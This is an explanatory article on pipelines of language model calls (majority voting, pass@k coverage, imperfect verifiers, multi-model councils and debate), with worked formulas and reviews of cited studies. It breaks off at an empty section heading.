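# Pipelines of prompted language models and what they show about capability

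## What a pipeline of model calls is

A pipeline of language model calls sends several prompts to one or more language models and uses a program or another model to combine the outputs into one result. Some pipelines ask a model the same question five times and keep the most common answer. Others have one model criticize another's answer, or split a long job into pieces and give each piece to a separate call. Engineers build pipelines because the result is often better than a single answer from the same model. Researchers study them partly because, when the result improves, it is not obvious whether the pipeline has added an ability or only used more computing time on one the model already had.

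### The vocabulary

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings (its parameters) come from training on text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. This is called sampling an answer. The choice of token is usually random, so the same question can get different answers.

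A prompt is the text given to a model. As Wu, Terry and Cai explain in *AI Chains* (2021), it can describe the task or show a few worked examples and leave the model to continue the pattern. The context window is the most text a model can take in at once, often hundreds of thousands of tokens in recent models. The context load is the amount of text within that limit that the model has to attend to in a given call. The model keeps nothing from one prompt to the next, so an earlier answer must be copied into any later prompt that builds on it.

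Many current models write out working before they answer, and the tokens they spend on it go by the name of reasoning tokens or thinking tokens. Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, give this a compact form. With Q for the question, T for the written-out thought and A for the answer,

p(A, T | Q) = p(A | T, Q) · p(T | Q).

The model first samples a thought, then samples an answer based on it. A good thought makes a correct answer more likely, and an unlucky one can lead the model to miss a question it usually gets right. Researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, to measure how often the model is right.

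A call is one prompt sent to a model and the one output it returns. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) defines a thread as a sequence of calls in which each call reads only the task and the thread's earlier outputs. A pipeline is any arrangement of several calls that produces one result, whether a programmer fixes it beforehand or a model chooses it along the way.

### What extra calls can buy

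One use for extra calls is more samples. The probability that a model gives answer A, whatever its reasoning, is a sum over every thought that could lead there:

p(A | Q) = Σ_T p(A | Q, T) · p(T | Q).

Nobody can sum over all possible strings of text. Dohan and colleagues point out that self-consistency gets around this by sampling several thoughts with their answers and keeping the most common answer. Seen this way, the vote estimates the answer the model is most likely to give, and it is less affected by chance than a single sample. Combining several attempts at the same task, by a vote or some other selector, is called redundancy.

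Extra calls can also lengthen a single thread. For example, the model drafts an answer in the first call, looks for mistakes in the draft in the second, and writes a corrected version in the third. Each call includes the earlier text, so the model can build on its previous work, but no text comes from outside the thread.

Calls can also carry messages between threads, which is what people usually mean by several "agents" working together. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts a system as communicating if at least one call reads another thread's output, even if the model then ignores it. The number of different models does not matter under this rule. Three models from three companies do not communicate if their answers only go to a simple vote, because no model reads another's text. A system that samples one model five times does communicate if a sixth call reads the five answers and writes a synthesis.

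*PACE* contains a short proof about what messages between models can add. If every participant receives the same evidence, and none privately holds anything else relevant to the answer, then the transcript of their discussion contains no information about the answer that the evidence lacked. The proof assumes an ideal reader who extracts everything from a text. Real models don't, and they do better with more intermediate reasoning, which a discussion is one way to provide. A group of different models also fits the premise poorly, since each learned somewhat different things in training and so arguably brings private evidence. Still, the result is a reason to check, for any discussion among models, whether any participant knew something the others did not.

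### Communication is not division

Passing messages between calls and dividing a task are separate choices, but published comparisons often fail to distinguish them. In a council, several models answer the same question, and then one or more calls review or merge the answers, so messages are passed without dividing the task. Dividing a task, known in the literature as decomposition, means replacing the question with several different ones and giving them to separate calls.

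A pipeline can divide a task without any conversation among threads. The running example in *AI Chains* is to rewrite blunt feedback on a talk so that it is friendly and offers a concrete suggestion on each point. The feedback says that Alex's slides have too many words, the presentation meanders, and Alex does not engage the audience. Asked to do the whole rewrite in one call, the model produced a mostly impersonal paragraph that lacked suggestions for some of the problems. Wu and colleagues then split the work into steps: extract the separate problems, think up suggestions for each, and compose a friendly paragraph from the problems and suggestions. Run in order, these steps form a single thread, since each reads only the task and what earlier steps produced.

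### One question through four designs

Suppose an analyst has a company's annual report, 200,000 tokens long, and wants to know whether the company's debt grew faster than its revenue over three years, and why. (The figures here are invented for illustration.)

In the simplest design, the prompt contains the whole report and the question, and the model has to find the numbers, compare them and explain the difference in a single call.

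With five votes, the same prompt goes to the same model five times and a program counts the answers. This works well for the yes-or-no half of the question but not for the "why", because the five explanations will be worded differently and a program cannot tally them. Dohan and colleagues note in a footnote that counting answers is practical because most standard benchmarks have answers only a couple of words long.

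A three-model council sends the report and the question to three different models, and a fourth call reads their answers and merges them. If each model also reviewed the others' answers before the merge, the total would be seven calls. In a debate, models answer, read each other's answers and answer again. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a general count of about K × T calls for K agents over T rounds, so three models over two rounds make six calls, not counting the call that writes the final answer.

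The last design has a planner and workers. The first call gets only the question and the table of contents, and sets four subtasks: collect debt figures from the balance sheets, collect revenue figures from the income statements, find management's reasons for borrowing, and check the notes for changes in accounting rules. Each worker call gets about 15,000 tokens of relevant pages. A sixth call writes the answer from the workers' notes. A handoff is any point where one call's output becomes another's input, and information can be lost there. If the planner never sends a worker to the note on leases, its contents won't reach any later call.

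| Design | Calls | Report text read (tokens) | Messages between threads? | Task divided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | 200,000 | No | No |
| Five votes | 5 | 1,000,000 | No | No |
| Three-model council | 4 | 800,000, if the merging call also gets the report | Yes | No |
| Planner with four workers | 6 | about 60,000 | Yes | Yes |

The planner design makes the most calls but processes the least text, less than a third as much as the single call. The number of calls is therefore a poor guide to cost, and an even worse guide to how hard each call's task is.

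### A short history

The idea of combining small pieces of thinking is older than the models now used for it. In May 2018 the research organisation Ought gave a presentation on what it called factored cognition, which means breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks the reader to imagine having 15 minutes to answer a question and up to 100 fast copies of oneself to delegate to, each with 100 copies of its own. Requesters on crowdsourcing platforms were already doing a simpler version of this, splitting jobs such as text editing into small steps for paid workers, and Wu and colleagues name those workflows as their inspiration.

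*AI Chains*, posted in October 2021 and presented at a conference the following spring, applied the practice to language models under the name "chaining", in which the output of one step becomes input for the next. In its study, 20 people did tasks with and without a chain, using the same underlying model, and got better results with the chain about 82% of the time. They could also edit the text between steps, so they were responsible for some of the improvement. *PromptChainer* followed in March 2022 with a visual tool for connecting prompts.

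In July 2022 Dohan and colleagues proposed a general theory that treats a whole arrangement of model calls as one probabilistic program whose random variables are pieces of text. They called such a program a language model cascade. Written-out reasoning, checking by a second model and the use of a calculator are all special cases. The term has since gained a second meaning. In *Language Model Cascades* (2024), a different paper with the same main title, a cascade tries the cheapest model first and calls a more expensive one only if the first answer fails a test for uncertainty. Tools for building pipelines also appeared in 2022. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) lists several, including Ought's own tutorial and LangChain, a Python library for applications that chain models with each other or with outside tools.

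*From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) traces the phrase "compound AI systems" to a 2024 post from Berkeley's AI research group. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) defines them as systems that tackle AI tasks using multiple interacting components. The components may be search engines or databases, so the term covers more than pipelines of calls. The same survey notes that people use it interchangeably with "multi-agent systems" and "language model pipelines", which helps explain why researchers on these subjects so often misunderstand one another. For fixed arrangements, *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) describes the system as a graph without loops in which each node is a module, typically a model call, and each arrow carries one module's output to another. As late as March 2024, *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* reported finding no earlier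 study of how the number of calls affects a system's performance.

Councils reached a wider public in November 2025, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, posted a small program called llm-council. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) reproduces his description, in which several models answer a question, the models review and rank each other's answers, and a "Chairman" model writes the final response. According to VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy*, the program used four models by default and didn't tell them which model had written each answer. Each question therefore took nine calls, four for the answers, four for the reviews and one for the final response.

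Perplexity, an AI search company, released a commercial version of the idea in February 2026. Its Model Council runs a query on three models at once. CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem* lists Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 among its examples. A separate model then merges the results and shows where the three agreed, according to Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026). This makes four calls, with the same structure as the council in the example above.

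### What counts as a single model

All of this assumes that one can tell a pipeline from a model. With some products one can't, at least from the outside.

The clearest case is Grok 4.20. xAI's documentation, *Multi Agent*, describes a version called grok-4.20-multi-agent. A developer sends it one prompt and gets back one answer, as with any other model, but either 4 or 16 agents discuss the query and a leader agent writes the response. By default the user sees only the leader's answer and tool calls, though xAI bills for the tokens of every agent. In some programming interfaces, a setting called "reasoning effort" determines the number of agents, with low or medium giving 4 and high or extra-high giving 16. For many other models, a setting of that name controls how long the model thinks, so an experimenter who turns it up to get longer thinking may get more agents instead. The name "Grok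 4.20" alone also doesn't identify which version was used, because Vercel, which resells access to the model, lists the multi-agent version (released on 9 March 2026) beside variants built for individual reasoning or for speed.

Google's Deep Think is harder to classify. OODA Loop's *Google rolls out Gemini Deep Think AI* calls it the company's first publicly available multi-agent model. Google's own *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) describes "parallel thinking techniques" that let the system generate many ideas at once and revise or combine them over time. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) describes parallel reasoning that explores several hypotheses simultaneously. Neither Google source mentions agents, threads or calls. Combining ideas from separate threads would count as communication under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, and Deep Think may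 well do this, but Google has not said so. Google does say it developed new training methods to encourage the model to use these extended reasoning paths. If so, the model's parallel reasoning comes partly from its training, and it would be odd to describe Deep Think as a pipeline wrapped around an ordinary model.

"Single model" can mean one network, one call or one product, and a system can be single in one of these senses but not the others. Dohan and colleagues used many calls to one network, Google's LaMDA, to play Twenty Questions, with LaMDA as both the player who knows the secret word and the player who guesses it. Perplexity's council is one product that uses several companies' networks. A request to the multi-agent Grok looks like one call but contains many, and xAI does not state whether the agents share a network.

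Pipelines can also be nested. In Google DeepMind's mathematics system Aletheia, one component proposes a solution, a second checks it and a third revises it, repeating until the checker accepts or the attempts run out. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that the whole system runs on a version of Deep Think, so what Aletheia's designers would count as one call may itself be a small pipeline. The boundary between a single call and a pipeline may also shift over time. CSET's *AI System to Model Innovation*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests watching compound systems for early signs of what frontier models will later be able to do.

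Calls can be counted only down to the level that the maker discloses. Below that level, total tokens are the better measure, where they are visible. A developer using the multi-agent Grok can see the total in the usage record. When Deep Think launched in the Gemini app, subscribers got a fixed number of prompts a day and could not see a token count.

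## Asking the same question many times

The simplest pipeline sends the same prompt to the same model several times, so any improvement comes from redundancy alone. The apparent improvement depends heavily on how one uses the answers.

Self-consistency takes the most common answer from many samples. It works when sound reasoning tends to lead to the same answer and faulty reasoning leads to different ones. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) credits the method to 2022 work by Wang and colleagues with Google's PaLM-540B. It adds that Google later used a vote over 32 samples to set a record with Gemini Ultra on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

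Coverage, also known as pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem that the model solves one time in a hundred has a 63% chance of being solved at least once in 100 attempts, and is almost certain to be solved in 1,000. Coverage is the accuracy a user would get if someone could read all the answers and always recognize a correct one.

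### Estimating coverage

One could measure pass@k by drawing exactly k attempts per problem and checking whether any is right, but the result would be noisy. Researchers usually draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use this formula and credit it to a 2021 paper on code generation by Mark Chen and colleagues. The fraction is the share of possible k-sized groups that contain no correct attempt.

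Suppose a model makes five attempts at a problem and two are right. The five attempts form ten pairs, three of which contain only wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, because every pair is a fair trial of two attempts. A shortcut is to put the observed accuracy of 2/5 into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives 0.64, but this method is too low on average. The estimate for a whole benchmark is the average of the estimates for its problems.

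The formula works only up to k = n, and estimating pass@k beyond that requires assumptions. If a model gets one attempt per problem and its accuracy is 50%, pass@2 could be 0.75, if it has an even chance on every problem, or 0.50, if it always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) generalizes this to n attempts per problem, which determine only n moments (the mean, the spread and so on) of the distribution of difficulty. Even an unlimited supply of problems would not determine pass@k beyond n attempts, so a forecast of coverage at 10,000 attempts based on 100 depends partly on the curve the forecaster chose.

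### How coverage grows

Brown and colleagues drew enough samples to measure much of the curve directly. They used five benchmarks: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), formal proofs in the language Lean (MiniF2F), competitive programming (CodeContests) and real bug reports from software projects (SWE-bench Lite). On the first four, they drew 10,000 independent answers per problem from two of Meta's Llama 3 models. For the bug reports, they used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct and stopped at 250 attempts because each one was a whole session of reading and editing files.

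DeepSeek's model solved 15.9% of the bug reports in one attempt, and at least one of 250 attempts succeeded on 56% of them. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests with 10,000 attempts. Repetition could also be cheap. Five attempts per bug report with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per report with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. These models are now far behind the frontier, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

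High coverage does not always indicate skill, because a model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually produce any answer, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. The coverage of Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose from 0.27% to 57% with repeated attempts on MATH, where only the final answer counts, and some of those hits may have been lucky guesses. The researchers checked for guesswork by reading 105 chains of reasoning that had led Llama-3-8B-Instruct to correct answers on GSM8K, and judged over 90% of them sound. That check covered a much stronger model on easier problems, so it does not show how many of Pythia's correct answers were guesses. Repetition also does not always help within a feasible number of attempts, since none of the Pythia models solved any CodeContests problems in 10,000 tries.

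For most tasks and models, coverage c roughly followed log c ≈ a·k^b, with a and b both negative. Once coverage is high, the share of unsolved problems therefore falls as a power of k, the number of attempts. This is much slower than the exponential decline for any one problem, which has a (1 − p)^k chance of remaining unsolved if each attempt succeeds with probability p. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces the slower decline to the problems with very small p.

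*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) contains a short derivation. If P(p) describes how success rates are spread over the benchmark, then

1 − pass@k = ∫ (1 − p)^k P(p) dp.

After many attempts, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with p below about 1/k, so only the shape of P near zero matters. If P(p) behaves like c·p^(α−1) there (c is now a constant), the integral approaches the power law c·Γ(α)·k^(−α), where Γ(α) is another constant. In the simplest case, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the miss rate is exactly 1/(k + 1), or 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If every problem had p = 0.5 instead, 9 attempts would leave only 0.2% unsolved. Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate in *When More Sampling Hurts* that halving the misses takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is twice as many when α is 1 and sixteen times when α is 1/4.

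The evidence is mixed on whether extra attempts help strong models more than weak ones. Brown and colleagues found that models from the same family had coverage curves of similar shape, shifted sideways on a logarithmic scale, so a weaker model needed a roughly constant multiple of a stronger model's attempts to match its coverage. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the power law became steeper as training compute increased, so better-trained models gained more from each extra attempt. A pure sideways shift would have left the steepness unchanged. The two works studied different models and mostly different tasks, which may fully explain the discrepancy.

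### Somebody has to pick the answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct, even one in 10,000, but a user wants one answer. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried three ways to choose an answer without the answer key: a majority vote, a reward model (a second model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

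Voting stops improving with more samples because a right answer that turns up once in a thousand samples does not change which answer is most common. Bay and Yearick prove that with unlimited samples the accuracy of a vote settles at the share of problems whose most common answer is correct, which they call the modal ceiling. They reanalysed Brown and colleagues' logs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K and found 77% accuracy for a single sample, 87% for the vote, and essentially 100% coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample). In a separate log, a one-billion-parameter Llama model answered each of 500 MATH problems 256 times. A single sample was right about 27% of the time and coverage reached 88%, but the vote levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples.

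An answer can win the vote without a majority. In that second log, the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems it usually got wrong. On those problems, its errors were spread over many different answers, so the correct answer was still the most common. Open-ended numerical questions have this advantage over yes-or-no questions, where all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

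### Why more votes can lower accuracy

The two-option case is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a model answers a question five times, each time independently and with probability p of being right. The majority is right if at least three answers are:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

With p = 0.70 this comes to 0.84, and with p = 0.40 it comes to 0.32. Voting makes the favoured answer win more often, whether or not it is correct. A benchmark split evenly between these two kinds of question gives the following results.

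| Votes | Accuracy where p = 0.70 | Accuracy where p = 0.40 | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 21 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| 101 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Accuracy on the mix of easy and hard questions peaks at 0.584 with 11 votes, then declines until the pipeline does worse than a single call. Accuracy on the easy questions rises quickly and has little room to improve after 21 votes. On the hard questions, the chance of a correct answer from a single call is closer to 50%, so accuracy falls more slowly and keeps falling after the gains on the easy questions have run out.

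Chen and colleagues found the same rise and fall in real data. They put four sets of multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. One set, AVERITEC, has 500 claims to check, with four possible verdicts for each. As the number of calls went from 2 to 1,000, accuracy rose and then fell. They attributed this to voting having opposite effects on easy and hard claims. On one easy claim, the model gave the right verdict 67% of the time, so more calls made the vote more reliable. On a hard one, it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so with enough calls the vote was always wrong.

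Having the model first filter out answers it judges incorrect did not remove the problem. On a set of physics questions, the accuracy of the filtered vote fell and then rose as the number of answers grew. This can happen when the model is right about half the time on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the hard ones.

For a two-option benchmark with a share α of easy questions, where the model is right with probability p₁ on the easy ones and p₂ on the hard ones, Chen and colleagues derive the best number of votes for the rise-and-fall case:

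K* = 2 · log[ (α / (1 − α)) · (2p₁ − 1) / (1 − 2p₂) ] / log[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ].

The example above gives K* = 10.4, and the nearest odd number is 11. These probabilities are unknown in practice, but the researchers showed that a curve fitted to results from a few call counts could predict accuracy at others. The decline is not inevitable. In the log of 256 attempts per problem that Bay and Yearick studied, average accuracy levelled off. Whether it falls depends on how many questions have a wrong answer as their most common one, and on how narrowly that answer leads.

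### Failures that every sample shares

The calculation so far treats samples as independent. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, add dependence with a common shock. Each sample is wrong with probability ε. With probability ρ, a single random draw decides all N samples, so they are all right or all wrong. Otherwise each sample gets its own draw.

Under this rule, two samples are both wrong with probability ρε + (1 − ρ)ε². If they were independent, that probability would be ε². The difference is ρε(1 − ε), and dividing it by the variance of one sample, ε(1 − ε), shows that the correlation between two samples is exactly ρ. A majority vote over an odd number N of samples then fails with probability

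ρε + (1 − ρ) · P(most of N independent samples are wrong).

If ε is below one half, the second term shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the first term stays constant. With ε = 0.30 and ρ = 0.2, five votes reduce the error rate from 0.30 to 0.19, and no number of votes can reduce it below 0.06.

Each question has its own error rate, and with enough votes the answer to a two-option question ends up wrong whenever that rate is above one half. The floor is the share of such questions, plus half of any whose rate is exactly one half. It can't generally be calculated from the average error rate ε and the correlation between samples ρ, because these determine only the mean and variance of the rates across questions, not how many rates are above one half. The formula ρε gives the floor only for the common shock.

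Voting can affect two benchmarks very differently even when they have the same average error rate and the same correlation between errors. On one invented benchmark, the model is wrong 45% of the time on about 65% of the questions and 2% of the time on the rest. On another, it is wrong 55% of the time on about 40% of the questions and 13% of the time on the rest. Both have an average error rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.2. With unlimited voting, the error rate falls to zero on the first and rises to 40% on the second.

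Anchan and Sen do derive an upper limit. For an average error rate below one half, the floor F satisfies

F ≤ ρε(1 − ε) / [ρε(1 − ε) + (½ − ε)²].

In their illustration, with an error rate of 5.5% and a correlation of 0.12, the limit is 3.1%, while the common shock would give 0.7%. The limit is useful when errors are rare, but for the two benchmarks above it is 51%, which rules out very little.

The common shock also poorly explains why repeated samples from one model are correlated. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sampling sessions with the same small Llama model. With the problem held fixed, the correlation was about 0.0007, so the attempts were practically independent. When they pooled all the problems, it was 0.40, almost entirely because some problems are harder than others. The attempts fail together on questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong, and asking again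 does not change which answer is most likely. Different models can also make the same mistakes, which limits how much councils help.

Bay and Yearick calculate that, because problems vary in difficulty, 10,000 attempts at one problem are worth only about two independent observations for estimating a model's average accuracy on a benchmark. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore learns more by adding problems than by repeating the same ones.

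### Checkers that accept wrong answers

If a pipeline has a verifier, a program that can tell whether an answer is right, it can keep sampling until an answer passes instead of taking a vote. The correct answer then doesn't have to be the most common one. Lean's proof checker comes close to being a perfect verifier, but most verifiers don't. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies what happens when some wrong answers pass.

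Suppose each attempt at a problem is correct with probability p, every correct attempt passes, and a wrong attempt passes with probability f. The first answer to pass is correct with probability

p / [p + (1 − p)f].

The number of attempts does not appear in this expression, so more attempts raise the chance that some answer passes without making that answer more likely to be correct. If p is 0.10 and f is 0.05, accuracy cannot exceed 0.69, and no number of attempts can match a stronger model that is right 80% of the time in one call.

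Stroebl and colleagues tested this on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests (small programs that run the code on sample inputs) as the verifier and much more extensive tests to measure correctness. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution that converted decimals to whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. These false passes increased almost linearly as a model's single-attempt accuracy fell. Several of the weaker models could not have matched one call to GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

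The researchers also asked how many attempts would be best if computing were free but delivering a faulty program did harm. When that harm was four times the benefit of delivering a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested. Easy tasks get solved early, so the tasks left after many failures are hard ones, where an answer that passes is more likely to be wrong. The risk grew faster for some models than for others, and the researchers could not say why.

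Their experiment used human-written tests, short tasks and models that are now old, so its exact numbers will not carry over to current systems. The formula does not depend on those details, and it also gives a reason for caution about coverage figures for code. In *Large Language Monkeys*, the benchmark's own tests decided whether any of the 250 attempts had fixed a bug, so a faulty fix that passed those tests counted as a success. Brown and colleagues did report other flaws in the checks. For 11.3% of the bug reports, the tests gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same code.

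An imperfect verifier can do further harm if it guides the attempts instead of only judging them at the end. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* compares plain repeated sampling with a search in which a verifier scores partial solutions and decides which to continue. The search did better with few samples but fell behind with many, which the paper attributes to errors in the verifier's ranking. Other work, including *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), tries to get more out of unreliable verifiers, since choosing better among existing samples can raise accuracy without changing the model.

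### Many short attempts or one long one

The same amount of compute could instead go into letting the model think longer in a single call. Unlike voting, longer thinking can change which answer the model favours. But a single chain of reasoning may go wrong early and never recover.

Anchan and Sen compare a vote over N attempts, each with a thinking budget of b tokens, with one call given N × b tokens. They assume that longer thinking can lower the error rate only to ε∞. As N grows, the vote's error rate approaches its shared-failure floor F. The vote wins for all sufficiently large N if F is below ε∞, and the single long call wins if F is above it. If the two are equal, the result depends on the budget. For the common shock, F is ρε, where ε is now the error rate of one short attempt, so the vote eventually wins when ρ is less than ε∞/ε.

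In their example, a short attempt is wrong 16.1% of the time and unlimited thinking would reduce this to 8%, so the threshold is a correlation of about 0.5. With a correlation of 0.2, a vote among three short attempts has an error rate of 8.8%, against 9.1% for one call three times as long. More attempts can reduce the vote's error rate to 3.2%, so its advantage grows with the budget. With a correlation of 0.8, voting can't reduce the error rate below 12.9%, and the long call is more accurate.

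Suppose a selector replaces the vote and returns the correct answer with probability r whenever at least one sample contains it. Anchan and Sen's formula then puts the error floor at (1 − r) + rρε. With a correlation of 0.2 and a selector that succeeds nine times in ten, the floor is 12.9%, which is worse than both the vote and the long call, so a selector has to be very good to be worth using instead of a vote.

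The theorem shows which quantities to measure, but Anchan and Sen did not measure ε∞ for any real model. They assumed that it exists and chose illustrative values. The theorem also applies only in the limit, so choosing between five short attempts and one call five times as long requires running both on the same questions.

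## Councils and debate among models

Repeated sampling doesn't change which answer a model is most likely to give, and a vote over the samples only makes that answer more likely to win. The most likely answer can change when a model call is given the answers from other calls. The model may correct an error in its working or adopt a better argument, but it may also abandon a correct answer because the others disagree. Whether discussion is more accurate than a vote depends largely on whether it corrects wrong answers more often than it replaces correct ones.

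### Three protocols

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model, which they called agents, answer the same question separately. A program then pasted the other agents' answers into each agent's next prompt, along with a request for an updated response. This step can be repeated for several rounds. The agents usually reach the same answer, and if they don't, a vote can decide it.

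In one example, agents had to find the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Agent 1 guessed at values and got 225. Agent 2 worked out that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595. After reading both solutions, Agent 1 corrected its number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. A round later it accepted 595. Prompts that encouraged agents to trust their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers.

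*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes Mixture-of-Agents, a method that arranges models in layers. Each model in the first layer answers the question. Each model in a later layer receives the question and all the answers from the layer before, then writes a new answer. In the smallest version, several models answer and a single call merges their answers. Unlike a debater, which revises its own answer, a model in a later layer uses all the answers it receives as source material.

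In Karpathy's llm-council, the members rank one another's answers before a chairman model writes the response. According to VentureBeat, the default members were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, and the chairman was Gemini 3. The members judge the anonymous answers for accuracy and insight, but none revises its own answer afterwards. The rankings are only text in the chairman's prompt, alongside the question and the answers, so the response may still draw on an answer that the members ranked low.

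Du and colleagues tested debate with three copies of ChatGPT over two rounds. On arithmetic with six two-digit numbers, a single agent was right 67% of the time, a majority vote 69% and debate 82%. On grade-school word problems the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, with margins of error of about four points, so debate's lead over the vote on these problems could be chance. Debate used more model calls than the vote. But it sometimes reached the right answer even when every agent started out wrong, which a vote over the first answers could not do.

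Wang and colleagues reported that Mixture-of-Agents, a system using only open-source models, scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to open-ended requests. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 57.5%. Because Mixture-of-Agents made many model calls per request and GPT-4o was called only once, the comparison can't separate the benefit of mixing models from the benefit of making more calls.

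### A council takes the medical licensing exam

*Collaborative intelligence in AI* (Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues, PLOS Digital Health, 2025) makes a more careful comparison with voting, using 325 sample questions from the US medical licensing exam. Five instances of GPT-4 answered each question. If all five chose the same option, the process stopped. Otherwise a facilitator, which also used GPT-4, summarized the competing arguments, wrote a question about the point in dispute and asked the five to answer again, repeating this until they agreed.

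The council answered 94.7% of the questions correctly, while a majority vote over its members' first answers was correct on 91.7%. The council's special prompts cannot explain the difference, because the vote used the same answers that the discussions started from. The members' first answers differed on 65 questions.

| Majority of first answers | Right after discussion | Wrong after discussion |
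|---|---|---|
| Right | 44 | 2 |
| Wrong | 10 | 9 |

Discussion corrected ten wrong verdicts and made two correct ones wrong. The paper's text mentions only one of those two, and its overall totals imply a net gain of ten questions instead of eight. On either count, the evidence for discussion comes from about ten questions. The questions that divided the models also took several rounds each, and the researchers did not try using those extra calls for a larger vote.

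The council never reached a correct answer when no member had started with one, but this is weak evidence of a strict limit on what discussion can do. There were only ten such questions, and on seven of them the members all chose the same wrong option, so there was no discussion. Only the other three tested whether members could find an answer that none of them had at the start, and in the debates of Du and colleagues, agents sometimes did.

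The GPT-4 version dates from March 2023 and is far behind current models. One advantage of its age is that its training data ended before the exam questions came out. But the study can't show how much a newer model would gain from discussion, since it would probably make fewer mistakes and might make different ones.

### Picking the best draft

A much larger effect points the other way. Kaushal and Singh (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, put 270 questions to a council of five small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and ran the whole test with three random seeds. In their baseline, GPT-4o read the five drafts and picked the best one. They compared this with three alternatives:

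- GPT-4o-mini ranked the drafts without knowing which model had written each.
- A model scored the drafts on several criteria, and the highest total won.
- Five "defenders" each argued for one draft, and GPT-4o chose the winner.

The baseline had a win rate of 82.5%, against 13.8% for the debate, 3.2% for the blind ranking and 0.6% for the scoring.

However, GPT-4o both picked the baseline's draft and judged the comparison. A model that has just chosen one draft as the best of five will probably prefer it again, right or wrong, so some of the 82.5% may reflect only GPT-4o agreeing with itself. The debate, the one alternative in which GPT-4o also made the final choice, came closest to the baseline, which fits this explanation. Every question had a reference answer, but Kaushal and Singh report how often the judge preferred each output, not how often each was correct.

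Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the outputs again as a check. It agreed with GPT-4o in 68.4% of cases overall and in 78.1% of those that the baseline had won, so the lead is probably not all an artefact, though Haiku was itself a member of the council. The win rates are also hard to interpret because they add up to about 100%, as if all four methods had competed for one win per question, but the paper describes separate contests between each protocol and the baseline.

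The blind ranking also isn't a discussion in the ordinary sense. It differs from the baseline mainly in that a weaker model chooses, so its poor result is little evidence of what happens when models exchange arguments. The study suggests that a useful comparison for any council is a strong model that reads the drafts and picks one. That method took about 6,400 tokens per question, against 15,900 for the debate.

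### Why debate may add nothing

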